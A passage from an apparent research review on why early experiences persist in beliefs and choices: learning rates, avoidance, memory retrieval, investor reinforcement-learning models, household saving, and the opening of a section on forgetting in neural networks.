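A learner that moves its estimate by a share α of each prediction error is computing a weighted average of its starting estimate and everything it has observed. With a learning rate of 0.1, a new observation enters the estimate with a weight of 0.1, and everything already in the estimate keeps nine tenths of its weight. The next observation shrinks the earlier weights by a tenth again. If αₖ is the learning rate at observation k, then after n observations

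weight on observation k = αₖ × (1 − αₖ₊₁) × (1 − αₖ₊₂) × … × (1 − αₙ).

The weight on the starting estimate is the product of (1 − α) over all n observations. An early observation therefore keeps a large weight only if the learning rate was high when it arrived and has been low since. The table shows how much weight the first ten of fifty observations keep under four rules, with rates capped at one.

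| Learning rate at observation t | Rate at the fiftieth observation | Weight on the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 10% | 1% |
| 2.3 ÷ t | 4.6% | 2% |
| 1 ÷ t | 2% | 20% |
| 1 ÷ t² | 0.04% | 93% |

A learning rate can fall throughout life and still give recent years more weight. If fifty observations counted equally, the first ten would carry 20 per cent of the total weight. A rate of 2.3 ÷ t, which roughly matches the American estimate for stock ownership (a λ of 1.3), gives them a tenth of that share. The rule that Malmendier and Nagel fitted to inflation forecasts gives them even less.

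If every learning rate is below one, the starting estimate keeps a lasting weight only when the rates add up to a finite number. Each update multiplies that weight by (1 − α), where α is the update's learning rate. Since (1 − α) is at most e^(−α), the weight is at most e raised to minus the sum of the rates, and it shrinks to zero if that sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the rates eventually become so small that all later updates together hardly reduce the weight.

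For example, the rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit, and after n observations the starting estimate has a weight of 1 ÷ (n + 1). The rates 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 0.64, and the weight on the starting estimate never falls below one half. If a learner with the second set of rates begins by expecting stocks to lose 10 per cent a year and then sees them gain 8 per cent every year, it will never expect a return better than −1 per cent.

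The household estimates do not show such a steep fall. When the rate is any fixed number divided by age, its running total grows without limit as age increases. An old experience therefore keeps losing weight, although a person may die before it has lost much.

A falling learning rate makes sense in a stable world, where averaging over more data reduces the effect of chance. When the world changes, it becomes a problem because the learner keeps averaging in data that no longer apply. Artificial networks can also become less able to learn from new data even at a constant learning rate, a separate problem called plasticity loss.

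People may also repeat an old choice after their estimates have changed. *Confidence Freeze* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants had unusual early success. The researchers fitted a model that separates the learning rate from a tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its value. Early success greatly increased that tendency, but this group also had a higher average learning rate, 0.86 compared with 0.72 in the group with normal success. At a rate of 0.86, three new outcomes leave an old estimate with less than 1 per cent of its weight, so slow learning can't explain why these participants kept making the same choices. Prompting participants to reflect on their own thinking reduced the effect by about 0.7 standard deviations.

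### Avoidance

A learner may also keep an old lesson because it never collects the evidence against it. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called this the hot stove effect. The name refers to a cat that has burnt itself on a hot stove and will not jump even on a cold one, an image Fujikawa repeats in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*.

Suppose an action is worth 0.3 each time, but a bad start has left the learner with an estimate of −0.5. The learner correctly estimates the alternative at 0. If it always takes the option with the higher estimate, it will never try the first action again, and its estimate for that action will stay at −0.5.

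Now suppose the learner tries the worse-looking option on 5 per cent of steps, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each try closes a tenth of the gap between the estimate and the true value, so after m tries the estimate is 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.9^m. The estimate turns positive at the tenth try, after about 200 steps, and from then on the learner prefers that option.

If the learner instead overestimates the action, valuing it at 0.5 when its true value is −0.3, it keeps choosing the action and soon discovers the mistake. The table shows how long each learner takes to work out whether the action's value is positive or negative.

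| Learner | Good action that looks bad | Bad action that looks good |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better-looking option | Never | 10 steps |
| Tries the other option on 5% of steps | About 200 steps | About 11 steps |

Both learners treat good and bad outcomes alike, but they differ in what they choose to sample, so mistaken pessimism lasts much longer than mistaken optimism.

The learner does not have to avoid an option completely for this to happen. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considered learners who merely take fewer samples of an option that has started badly. Each learner sees k payoffs from an option whose true average is zero, then h more if the first ones averaged above zero and l more if they did not. The learner finally averages everything. For normally distributed payoffs with standard deviation σ, the average error across learners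 is

−σ × √k × (h − l) ÷ (√(2π) × (k + l) × (k + h)).

Suppose learners see two payoffs from an option with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then ten more if the start was good but only one more if it was bad. Their average estimate is −0.14, and 59 per cent of them end up too pessimistic. If the first two payoffs average +1, the expected final average is 2/12, but if they average −1, it is −2/3, because fewer new payoffs dilute the bad start. The error grows with the standard deviation, so learners underestimate volatile options most. It disappears when good and bad starts are followed by the same number of payoffs.

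Denrell proved that the bias also affects learners who give more weight to the latest payoff. A person who favours recent experience can therefore still act on a very old one, because their latest experience of something they avoid may be decades old. Even among ideal learners, who take sample size into account and update by the rules of probability, most end up with estimates below the true average of the options they might have faced, although their errors cancel out on average. The bias fades as samples accumulate, which happens slowly for someone who tries an option once a decade.

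Slow learning can protect a learner from avoiding a good action after one bad outcome. Denrell and March found that learners are more willing to take risks and try new things when they adapt slowly or imprecisely, or recall past outcomes less reliably. For example, suppose a learner correctly values an action at 0.3 and then has one outcome of −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate drops to −0.13 and it gives up the action. With a rate of 0.05, the estimate drops to 0.09 and the learner continues. However, slow learners also persist longer with bad options.

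Avoidance preserves a lesson only if people learn little about what they avoid. It therefore cannot explain why inflation expectations stay high, since everyone who shops sees prices. People who own no stocks can still read how the market did, so avoidance could explain some of their reluctance to buy only if returns they read about influence them less than returns they earn. Several field studies of stock ownership support this condition, though none isolates why it holds.

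Overgeneralising can make avoidance worse. Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" in *The limits of learning* for a false belief that survives extensive experience. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes simulations and an experiment in which such a trap arises because people attend to only some features of what they are judging. For example, an investor who loses money on a badly run bank may conclude that all shares are dangerous. She then avoids good shares too, so she never learns that the trouble was with the bank.

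Children seem less prone to learning traps than adults. In the three studies in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, which used a task with such a trap, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the task's true structure better. These results don't support the idea that people fall into learning traps mainly in early childhood, although a laboratory game can't show how a child responds to a family's bankruptcy.

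Beyond these models, Denrell cites experiments that use the hot stove effect to explain patterns of risk-taking and why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Denrell also cites Dittmar and Duchin (2016), who used field data to show that the effect can account for how much risk company executives take.

### Memory retrieval

Experiments going back to the 1930s found that people can recover apparently forgotten material when the circumstances in which they learned it return. In both accounts above, by contrast, a faded lesson is gone unless new evidence restores it. Wachter and Kahana (2019) built a model of economic beliefs on the experimental finding in *A Retrieved-Context Theory of Financial Decisions*, whose final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024.

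The model distinguishes events, such as a bank failure, from context, the state of mind in which a person experiences them. It works as follows:

1. A person observes an event.
2. The event calls back a blend of the contexts in which the person met the same event before.
3. This mixes with the person's present state of mind: new context = (1 − ζ) × old context + ζ × retrieved context.
4. The new context brings to mind other events that the person experienced in similar contexts. The more strongly an event comes to mind, the more likely the person thinks it is.
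5. The person stores the new context in memory, together with the event or with what the event brought to mind.

The number ζ, between 0 and 1, sets how far one event can change the person's state of mind. Wachter and Kahana use 0.35 in their examples.

Context drifts gradually, so events that happen close together share much of it. Someone who lived through bank failures in 1929 and mass unemployment in 1930 would have stored the two in overlapping contexts, so a later bank failure could bring unemployment to mind. Similarly, in laboratory studies, people who recall one word from a list tend to recall nearby words next.

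Suppose a person's memory links the context of financial crisis equally to crises that passed and to crises that became depressions. After decades of calm, her current context contains no trace of crisis, and she puts the probability of a depression at zero. Then a large bank fails. With ζ at 0.35, her estimate jumps to 18 per cent, and two more periods of crisis raise it to 36 per cent. Ten calm periods bring it below 1 per cent, but another bank failure would immediately return it to 18 per cent.

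By contrast, a learner that kept only a running estimate of how often depressions occur would have no reason to change it after a bank failure, because a bank failure is not a depression. Wachter and Kahana use this difference to explain why the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 had such a large effect on share prices. In their full simulation, the fear of depression never quite returns to its old level, because people have stored thoughts of depression alongside ordinary events.

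Storing such thoughts can sustain a belief without any new evidence for it. Suppose someone remembers ten stock-market losses, four of which came with a depression. In the model's extreme case, where ζ is 1, each new loss makes her recall the old mixture, and she stores the new loss as 0.6 of an ordinary loss and 0.4 of a depression. After 100 more losses and no depression, she still expects 40 per cent of losses to come with one. If she had stored only what happened, the figure would be below 4 per cent.

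When ζ is below 1, the belief fades, but more and more slowly. How fast it fades also depends on how often a loss reminds her of the depression and on her state of mind at the time, so the number of years that have passed is not enough to predict how much of the belief remains. In Wachter and Kahana's simulation, people still held fewer stocks after 20 years than fully informed investors would. Early experience had a lasting influence in the simulation, but on average a smaller one than recent experience, which agrees with the household estimates.

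The model shows that retrieval could produce these patterns, but Wachter and Kahana did not fit it to household data. They also had to assume that people start with a strong, separate link between losses and depressions. When the model generated memories over a whole lifetime, the links were less clear-cut than their examples require.

Wachter and Kahana also draw on an experiment by Guiso and colleagues, in which students watched a scene from a horror film and then chose between a lottery and a sure payment. They demanded a premium about 50 per cent higher to take the lottery than students who had not watched the scene. In Wachter and Kahana's model, the film brings back a context of danger, so viewers think other misfortunes are more likely and take less risk. But fear might also have increased their dislike of risk directly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.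 In a field study closer to ordinary economic life, Cuculiza and colleagues found that financial analysts forecast lower company earnings around the anniversaries of terrorist attacks, when the date is a reminder of the attack but there may be no relevant news.

### The inflation surge of 2021

In *How Inflation Expectations De-Anchor*, Gennaioli, Leva and colleagues (2024) studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's survey, in which expected inflation had stayed near 3 per cent for years. It rose above 5 per cent around April 2021 and later reached 7 per cent. People over 65 raised their expectations sooner and further than people under 45, who caught up later. If learning rates fall with age, the younger group should have reacted more strongly to the same rise in inflation.

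The pattern also appeared in the Michigan survey and in surveys from Britain, the euro area and Japan, though less clearly in the last two. Around April 2021, prices were rising more slowly for what older Americans bought than for what younger people bought.

Gennaioli and colleagues explain the pattern by people's tendency to recall past experiences that resemble the present. Someone who sees inflation of 3 per cent recalls past years of about 3 per cent. When inflation reaches 9 per cent, only people who have lived through similarly high inflation recall such years. Older Americans had experienced the 1970s, but most younger ones had nothing comparable to recall.

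In the model, people also recall recent inflation more easily because present circumstances resemble recent ones, and early inflation more easily because they have gone over it many times. The researchers report that their data support extra weight on both early and recent inflation. This conflicts with the smooth decline that Malmendier and Nagel estimated, but their rule could not have detected this pattern. The finding does not imply that early inflation outweighs recent inflation.

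Older people might have reacted faster for other reasons. They could have learned in the 1970s that high inflation tends to persist, and so raised their forecasts more in response to the same news, even with a low learning rate. Gennaioli and colleagues compared their model with learning from experience and concluded that learning could not account for the sudden rise, the stronger reaction of the elderly and the later fall. Differences in attention are harder to rule out, because they assume in their model that everyone pays the same attention to inflation but cite evidence by Link and colleagues that attention depends on past experience.

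Their more distinctive test compares how people answer different questions. The New York survey asks for a single inflation forecast and, separately, for the chances that inflation will fall within various ranges. The average calculated from those chances was systematically lower than the single forecast. People seem to forget about falling prices unless a question mentions them, as the ranges do. Someone who consulted one stored estimate, however slowly formed, would have no reason to give inconsistent answers.

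### Reminders without news

A reminder that contains no information about the economy gives an even cleaner test. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on more than 4,000 Dutch households in *The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations*. They asked randomly chosen respondents to recall a time of personal financial or health trouble, then asked everyone to forecast inflation and house prices.

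Their model gives each kind of experience a chance of coming to mind:

chance of recalling an experience = similarity to the cue × number of such experiences ÷ the same product added up over all kinds of experience.

Suppose a woman remembers twenty periods of ordinary prices and five of money trouble, and her chance of recalling each period is proportional to its similarity to the question she is asked. A question about inflation has a similarity of 1 to each ordinary period and 0.2 to each period of money trouble, so she has a 1 in 21 chance of recalling money trouble. If a reminder raises the 0.2 to 1, the chance rises to 1 in 5, although she has learned nothing new about prices.

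The reminder raised expected inflation by 1.01 percentage points (the average forecast was 5.46 per cent) and expected house-price growth by 1.08 points (the average was 6.51 per cent). Recalling money trouble had a stronger effect than recalling illness. Reminded respondents also gave higher estimates of past inflation and wrote more about what they could afford when explaining their forecasts. This suggests the reminder changed what they remembered as well as their mood.

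People's money troubles also predict their inflation forecasts without any prompting. In earlier rounds of the same survey, from 2012 to 2022, households whose finances were one standard deviation worse expected inflation to be about half a percentage point higher, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. Bordalo and colleagues found that these troubles did not predict actual inflation, so the households were not simply better informed.

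The experiment is strong evidence that recall can change economic beliefs, because neither a falling learning rate nor avoidance would explain the effect of a reminder alone. It is weaker evidence about old economic lessons, because the researchers asked for forecasts directly after the reminder and the memories were of private misfortunes rather than a slump or a period of inflation.

### Where the predictions differ

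The three mechanisms can operate in the same person, but they predict different behaviour in some situations.

| Situation | Falling learning rate | Avoidance | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and old see the same surprise | The old react less | No difference if neither can avoid seeing it | Those with similar memories react more |
| The old lesson was too optimistic | It fades slowly | Trying the option soon corrects it | It can return when good times do |
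| A reminder brings no new evidence | No change | No change | Beliefs change |
| People try what they have shunned | Slow correction after long experience | Steady correction | Correction that a reminder can partly undo |

Inflation surveys give mixed support to the prediction about age. In the late 1970s young people expected higher inflation than old people did, as predicted if the learning rate falls with age, but in 2021 old people reacted first. Memory retrieval could explain both results, because in the 1970s few Americans of any age remembered long-lasting high inflation in peacetime. But this explanation came after the results, and we cannot confirm from the earlier surveys what people were remembering.

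The evidence on mistaken optimism is also mixed. Ampudia and Ehrmann found that booms fade from memory while crashes stay, which fits the avoidance explanation. But Lejarraga and colleagues found a clearer effect of booms in their experiment, which does not fit it.

Getting people to try what they have avoided would show whether they lack evidence or give it too little weight. Suppose two learners each estimate an action's value by averaging the outcomes they have seen, and both estimates are −0.5 when the true value is 0.3. A learner that has tried the action twice needs four more outcomes of 0.3 to make its estimate positive, while one that has tried it fifty times needs 84. Someone who gave up stocks after two bad years might therefore change their mind quickly once they owned some again.

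The closest evidence from real investors comes from share offerings in which a lottery decided who received shares. Ramadorai and colleagues found that applicants who won shares that later did well went on to buy similar stocks and to trade more in general. But everyone in the study had applied for shares, so it does not show how people who avoid the stock market would respond. It also does not test whether a faded lesson can return, which would require following the same investors from a crash, through a long recovery, to a later reminder of the crash.

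## Can learned action values explain experience effects?

In computer simulations, learned action values reproduce several patterns that economists find in household data. An action value is an estimate of how good a particular action is, such as keeping 70 per cent of savings in stocks. If people revise that estimate only when they take the action, an old return can affect it for years, even if they learn at a constant rate and have up-to-date beliefs about the market. It is much less certain that real investors rely on such values.

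### Two ways to value a choice

In *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior*, Barberis and Jin (2026) simulate an investor who decides each year how to divide her savings between stocks and a safe asset that pays nothing. She can put from 0 to 100 per cent in stocks, in steps of ten. Each year she has a 3 per cent chance of having to cash out, and she wants to maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth when that happens. Her reward each year is therefore the logarithm of her portfolio's growth factor, which is close to the percentage return when returns are small.

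She values each allocation in two ways. The model-free method starts when she makes her first investment, with every value at zero. After each year, she revises the value of the allocation she held:

new value = old value + α × (portfolio return + 0.97 × highest value of any allocation − old value).

The prediction error, in brackets, includes the highest current value because she can expect to choose again next year, unless she has had to cash out. Part of the error is also used to update the values of similar allocations, which is known as generalisation. In the standard version, the value of an allocation ten points from the one she held changes by about 22 per cent as much, and the value of one twenty points away hardly changes.

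In the model-based method, the investor keeps a list of past market returns and their probabilities. After each year, she gives the latest return a probability of α and multiplies the probability of every earlier return by 1 − α. If α is 0.5, last year's return has a probability of 50 per cent, the one before it 25 per cent, and so on. She then calculates how well each of the eleven allocations would do if future returns followed these probabilities. Her list includes returns from the 30 years before she began to invest, because she can look them up.

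She combines the two values in a weighted average:

value used = (1 − w) × model-free value + w × model-based value.

The number w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on model-based learning. She sometimes chooses allocations with lower values to learn more about them. Her chance of choosing an allocation is proportional to e^(s × value), so a higher s means less exploration. When s is 30, she is 1.8 times as likely to choose one allocation as another whose value is 0.02 lower.

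### Five years of updates

Barberis and Jin illustrate the two methods with an α of 0.5 and the same five market returns. The table shows the model-free values for an investor who uses only that method. The last column shows the model-based advantage of putting everything in stocks over putting nothing in them.

| Year | Market return | Allocation held | Its model-free value | Model-free value of 70% | Model-based advantage of stocks |
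|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17.4% | 70% | 0 → −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.085 |
| 2 | +18.3% | 30% | 0 → 0.027 | −0.065 | +0.041 |
| 3 | −1.3% | 100% | 0 → 0.006 | −0.065 | +0.015 |
| 4 | +12.8% | 30% | 0.027 → 0.045 | −0.065 | +0.068 |
| 5 | −16.6% | 40% | 0.010 → −0.007 | −0.065 | −0.057 |

In the first year she has 70 per cent in stocks and her portfolio loses 12.2 per cent, a logarithmic return of −0.130. All the values were zero, so the prediction error is also −0.130. Adding half of that error to the value of the 70 per cent allocation changes it to −0.065.

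In the second year she holds 30 per cent in stocks and her portfolio gains 5.5 per cent, a log return of 0.053. The value of the 30 per cent allocation rises by half of that, to 0.027. With 70 per cent in stocks she would have gained 12.8 per cent, but the model-free value of that allocation stays at −0.065 because she did not hold it.

An action's value can rise after a loss, as happens in the third year. She puts everything in stocks and loses 0.013 in log terms, but she can now expect about 0.026 from future years, which is 0.97 times the value of her best allocation. The prediction error is therefore slightly positive.

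After five years, the value of the 70 per cent allocation still reflects only the first year's crash. The model-based advantage of stocks, however, changes every year, whatever she holds. It becomes the average of its previous level and the latest logarithmic return, so by the fifth year the first crash has a weight of only about 3 per cent.

### How slowly old returns fade

Barberis and Jin simulated 300,000 investors with different market histories and measured how much each of the past 30 returns affected their final allocations. They did this separately for model-free and model-based learning, using 75 combinations of learning rate, exploration and concern for the future. The weight on past returns decayed at an average rate of 0.07 a year with model-free learning and 0.79 with model-based learning.

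At those rates, a return from ten years earlier has about half the weight of the latest return under model-free learning, but less than a thousandth under model-based learning. The weight decayed more slowly under model-free learning in all 75 comparisons, even though both methods used the same learning rate in each.

A simpler version, with only two allocations (all stocks or none), shows why. In the long run, if the market return is the same every year, the weight on an old return shrinks each year by a factor of

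- 1 − α under model-based learning
- 1 − α × p under model-free learning, where p is the chance that the investor holds stocks in a given year.

With an α of 0.5 and stocks held in half of all years, the factors are 0.5 and 0.75. After ten years, an old return keeps about 0.1 per cent of its original weight under model-based learning and 6 per cent under model-free learning. If the investor holds stocks in one year in ten, the model-free figure is 60 per cent. As with avoidance, old evidence lasts because the investor gathers little new evidence about that choice. With eleven allocations to choose from, this can happen simply because she usually holds a different one.

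A good year raises the value a model-free investor assigns to whatever allocation she held, even a low one, but it raises the value of a high allocation more. Model-free investors therefore buy more stocks, on average, after good returns. If the market rises 20 per cent, an investor with 80 per cent in stocks gets a logarithmic return of 0.148, while one with 20 per cent in stocks gets 0.039, so the first has a much stronger reason to repeat her choice.

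Unlike ordinary experience effects, this implies that two investors who live through the same boom may respond differently because one held many stocks at the time and the other held few. The second may be content to keep holding few. Testing this would require records of the same people's holdings and returns over many years, and so far Barberis and Jin have checked the prediction only in simulated data.

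### When distant returns count more than recent ones

In most versions of the model, recent returns still matter more than distant ones, but strong generalisation or little exploration can reverse the order.

Suppose an investor first puts 80 per cent in stocks and the market does well. If the value she assigns to an allocation twenty points away rises by more than two thirds as much as the value of the one she held, every allocation from about 60 to 100 per cent immediately gains a high value. She will then probably keep choosing from that range for many years. Her first returns continue to affect her holdings because they determined which allocations she tried afterwards.

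The effect is similar when the investor explores little. When s is above 80, the weights rise with distance over more than half of the 30 years. At s = 80, an allocation is about five times as likely to be chosen as one whose value is 0.02 lower, so an investor who does well early with one allocation rarely tries the others. Having fewer allocations to choose from also gives distant returns more influence.

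A learner can therefore show primacy even with a constant learning rate if early rewards lead it to keep repeating the same choice. But this pattern appears in only a few versions of the model, and it does not match the American household estimates.

### Holdings and stated expectations

Investors' holdings seem to depend on much older returns than their stated expectations do. Malmendier and Nagel estimate a λ of about 1.3 for stock ownership. Barberis and Jin fitted the same weighting rule to the stock market expectations that investors reported to Gallup between 1996 and 2011, and the best fit was a λ of about 37. The table shows how each value spreads the weight over the past 30 years.

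| Past returns | Holdings (λ = 1.3) | Expectations (λ = 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 7% | 72% |
| Last three years | 21% | 98% |
| More than ten years ago | 40% | Less than 0.1% |

In Barberis and Jin's account, people can use only model-based learning to make a forecast, because model-free learning contains no probabilities. They use both to choose an allocation. In all 480 versions of the model in which model-free learning had any weight, holdings depended more on distant returns than expectations did.

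This could also explain why investors act so weakly on their forecasts. Giglio and colleagues (2021) found that Vanguard customers who expected a return 1 percentage point higher held only about 1 percentage point more in stocks. The standard portfolio formula, with a risk aversion of 2 and a volatility of 20 per cent, gives a difference of 12.5 points. Versions that weighted the two kinds of learning equally came close to the observed 1 point on average.

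The gap between 1.3 and 37 may exaggerate how differently holdings and expectations react. The estimate for holdings adjusts for year, so it would miss much of the reaction if people of all ages bought stocks after a good year. The Gallup estimate includes such shared reactions because it follows expectations over time.

### Do the simulated investors show experience effects?

Barberis and Jin next simulated six groups of investors who entered the market at different dates. They counted a result as an experience effect if it met two conditions. Among the returns investors had earned since entering, recent ones had to matter more than distant ones. The weights also had to jump at the date of entry, so that the first return after it counted more than the last one before it.

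They tested 120 versions of the model at each of five values of w. With purely model-based learning, none produced an experience effect. With equal weight on the two kinds of learning, almost all did. Fewer did with purely model-free learning, because some versions gave distant returns more weight than recent ones.

The failure of the purely model-based versions does not rule out beliefs as a source of experience effects. In these versions, the investor treats a return she finds on a chart exactly like one she has lived through, so nothing makes the weights jump when she enters the market. If she formed beliefs only from the events of her own lifetime, as in Malmendier and Nagel's inflation model, she would show an experience effect without any model-free learning.

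The simulated experience also differs from Malmendier and Nagel's measure, which includes returns on stocks a household never owned. Barberis and Jin's investor starts model-free learning when she enters the market. If she holds no stocks, she earns nothing in a boom or a crash, so her model-free values can't reflect a crash she only watches. The model therefore poorly explains why Finnish workers in secure jobs later owned fewer stocks if the depression had hit their neighbours harder.

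Inattention is another possible explanation for holdings that change slowly. Barberis and Jin tested three versions in which investors use only model-based learning but often fail to act on it. Holdings in these versions also changed slowly and depended on distant returns. However, they usually depended more on the last return before investors entered the market than on the first one after, which is the opposite of an experience effect. This happens because investors pay attention when they enter but may not a year later. The comparison doesn't rule out other explanations, such as the recall of old memories.

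A model with so many adjustable numbers might fit almost any data. To check this, Barberis and Jin fit the model to the real patterns and to each of 100,000 artificial sets of patterns. The total squared error of the best fit was 0.115 for the real patterns and averaged 2.897 for the artificial ones, so the model is not flexible enough to fit everything. But this test is easy to pass, because the artificial patterns came from random curves that need not resemble any plausible investor's behavior. A harder test would be to predict the choices of real investors whose data played no part in designing the model.

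### Households that learn the value of saving

Kaplowitz (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, applies model-free learning to households that cannot borrow and decide each quarter how much to spend and save. An unemployed household receives 47 per cent of what it earns when working. A working household has a 6 per cent chance of losing its job by the next quarter, and an unemployed one has a 39 per cent chance of finding work, but households don't know these figures.

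A small neural network estimates how much any amount of savings will be worth to the household in future. The household chooses how much to spend by maximizing the sum of its satisfaction now and the estimated future value of its remaining savings. Kaplowitz first trains the network to match the values that a fully informed household would calculate. All simulated households start with this network, so only their own experience can move their estimates away from those values.

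When someone loses a job, the outcome is worse than the network predicted, and its estimate of future value falls. The estimates for different amounts of savings are linked, so they all tend to fall, but the drop is largest near the amount the household has now and smaller at higher amounts. This changes the curve of estimated value in two ways:

- The curve becomes steeper. Extra savings now seem to make a bigger difference, so the household spends less.
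- The curve bends more sharply. The benefit of each further dollar saved falls off faster, so the household spends more of a large transfer.

Kaplowitz illustrates this with a simple curve, in which the estimated value of savings a is a constant plus g₁a + g₂a². The best level of spending, c, then satisfies

1 ÷ c = 0.96 × (g₁ + 2 × g₂ × savings).

The table applies this formula to a household with a regular income of one unit, first when it has three units of cash and then after it receives a fourth.

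| Curve | g₁ | g₂ | Spending from three units | Share of the fourth unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.02 | 1.13 | 5% |
| Steeper | 1.3 | −0.02 | 0.86 | 3% |
| Steeper and more curved | 1.3 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 9% |

A steeper curve alone lowers both the household's spending and its response to a transfer. If the curve also bends more sharply, the household still spends less but responds more strongly to a transfer.

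### Spending after unemployment

Kaplowitz compares the full simulation with a study by Ganong and colleagues (2024) of the extra unemployment benefits that Americans received in 2020. Unemployed people whose savings had previously been low spent 53 cents of each extra dollar, while those whose savings had been higher spent 29 cents. The payments were large enough that neither group was short of cash at the time, so a standard model would predict little difference in spending.

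In the simulation, the corresponding figures were 50 and 34 cents. Kaplowitz divided the households by their starting savings and gave the unemployed ones a transfer eight quarters later. The starting savings were drawn at random, based on American wealth data, so they did not reflect earlier unemployment. The main comparison is therefore between households that began poorer and richer, and does not isolate the effect of losing a job.

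The gap shrank as the households spent longer learning. It was 26 cents when Kaplowitz divided them after five quarters, but 6 cents after 15 quarters, which is too small to distinguish from chance. By 30 quarters it had disappeared. The simulation matches the pandemic data best for households with only a few years of experience.

A change in beliefs about job risk did not produce both effects. Kaplowitz raised the perceived chances of losing a job and of staying unemployed by half, adjusted the probabilities to add up to one, and calculated the best plan for a household with those beliefs. The household saved more as a precaution and spent less at every level of savings, but it also spent a smaller share of a transfer, so its spending curve became both lower and flatter.

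This is evidence against one simple kind of pessimism under one set of economic assumptions, but beliefs may still play a part. The households in Kaplowitz's model have no explicit beliefs about unemployment, so it cannot explain the pessimism that Malmendier and Shen found in surveys. Ganong and colleagues suggest another possibility, that some households are simply more inclined to spend than others, but this would not explain why spending changes with experience.

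Among simulated households with the same income and savings, past unemployment has a small effect on spending. Kaplowitz's estimated coefficient on an index of past unemployment is −0.038, compared with −0.280 in Malmendier and Shen's survey data. The sizes are hard to compare because the simulation uses quarterly data and the survey covers two-year intervals. Kaplowitz writes in the abstract that the simulations "closely match" the empirical estimates, but later describes the agreement on this result as only broad and qualitative.

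The learned errors may also fade. In a single long simulation, the household's spending moved away from the fully informed plan at first, but most of the systematic error was gone after 240 quarters, or 60 years. The learning rate fell with the square root of time, slowly enough for later experience to keep correcting the network.

### Are there really two systems?

Much of the case for combining model-free and model-based learning comes from psychology experiments. In the best known, published by Daw and colleagues in 2011, participants first choose A or B. Each usually leads to its own pair of options, but 30 per cent of the time it leads to the other pair. Suppose a participant chooses A, reaches the pair that usually follows B, and wins a reward there. Model-free learning favours choosing A again because a reward followed it, while model-based learning favours B because B is more likely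 to lead back to the winning option.

Participants' choices showed both patterns, with about 60 per cent of the weight on model-free learning. Barberis and Jin got a similar 62 per cent by fitting their model to investors' expectations and holdings. The agreement is encouraging, but the fit used three of the patterns they had designed the model to explain.

Brain scans offer some evidence that living through an outcome differs from knowing about it. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, rises and falls with the prediction errors that model-free learning would produce. Dunne and colleagues (2016) scanned people while they played slot machines and while they watched others play, and found this signal only when they played. Such an experiment cannot show whether the values people learn from playing last for decades.

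Researchers disagree about how to interpret the choice experiments. Feher da Silva and colleagues (2023) suggest that participants in the A-or-B task may switch between model-based strategies. If so, some choices that look like repetition of a rewarded action could come from planning with a changing idea of how the task works. Barberis and Jin reply that this criticism applies to only part of the evidence and comes without a concrete alternative.

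People also seem to remember individual outcomes, which a running estimate does not store. *Explicit memory representations in decisions from experience* reports two experiments, with 282 and 1,818 participants, in which people sampled the outcomes of two lotteries. When the researchers told them to ignore particular outcomes, their preferences changed substantially. Someone who had kept only an overall value for each lottery could not easily remove one outcome from it.

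There is some evidence that people also learn from what they would have earned by choosing differently. An investor who did this would raise her estimate of the value of a 70 per cent allocation after a boom even if she had held only 30 per cent, so the influence of old returns would fade faster. Barberis and Jin leave this kind of learning out of their model.

Their conclusion has become more cautious. They wrote in their 2023 working paper of the same title that model-free learning "plays a significant role" in the behaviour of some investors, but changed this to "may play" in the 2026 version.

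### A goal that does not change

In both models, the agent's final goal stays the same. Barberis and Jin's investor always wants the highest expected logarithm of wealth, and Kaplowitz's household always gets the same satisfaction from a given level of spending. Experience changes only their estimates of how well an allocation or an amount of savings serves that goal. The values these agents learn are therefore instrumental, and neither model can show how such a value might become intrinsic. An investor who keeps 30 per cent in stocks for twenty years because it once paid well still values that allocation only as a means to her goal. If it did badly for long enough, its value would fall and she would choose another.

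## Do neural networks hold on to what they learned first?

Neural networks usually lose much of what they learned first when they are later trained on different data. Early learning survives only if later data doesn't correct it, the network has become worse at learning, or an agent avoids the experiences that would correct it. Many experiments that seem to show a lasting memory of early training actually show a reduced ability to learn.

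### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. The same weights serve many purposes, so a change that helps with a new task can ruin performance on an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have worked on it since at least 1989.

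Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, and its output is w₁ × first input + w₂ × second input. Both weights start at zero. The network first learns to output 2 when both inputs are 1, which brings each weight to 1. It then learns to output 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. This lowers w₁ to 0 but doesn't change w₂, which is multiplied by 0. On the original task the network now outputs 1 instead of 2, although weights of 0 and 2 would have suited both tasks.

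In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed that a network that recognises handwritten digits can forget some of what it learned first. They first trained it on data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained it mainly on the rare digits, and its errors on the common ones rose steadily.

Networks that forget in this way show a much stronger recency effect than American investors do. The question is what stops new data from replacing what a network learned earlier.

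### Blurred pictures and critical periods

Kittens that cannot see through one eye early in life may never gain normal sight in it. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested whether poor early input could do similar damage to a neural network. They trained networks to recognise objects in 32-by-32-pixel photographs. For the first part of training, they shrank each picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which blurred it much as a cataract would. They then switched to sharp pictures for another 160 epochs, or passes through the data, so that each network saw as many sharp pictures as one trained without any blurring.

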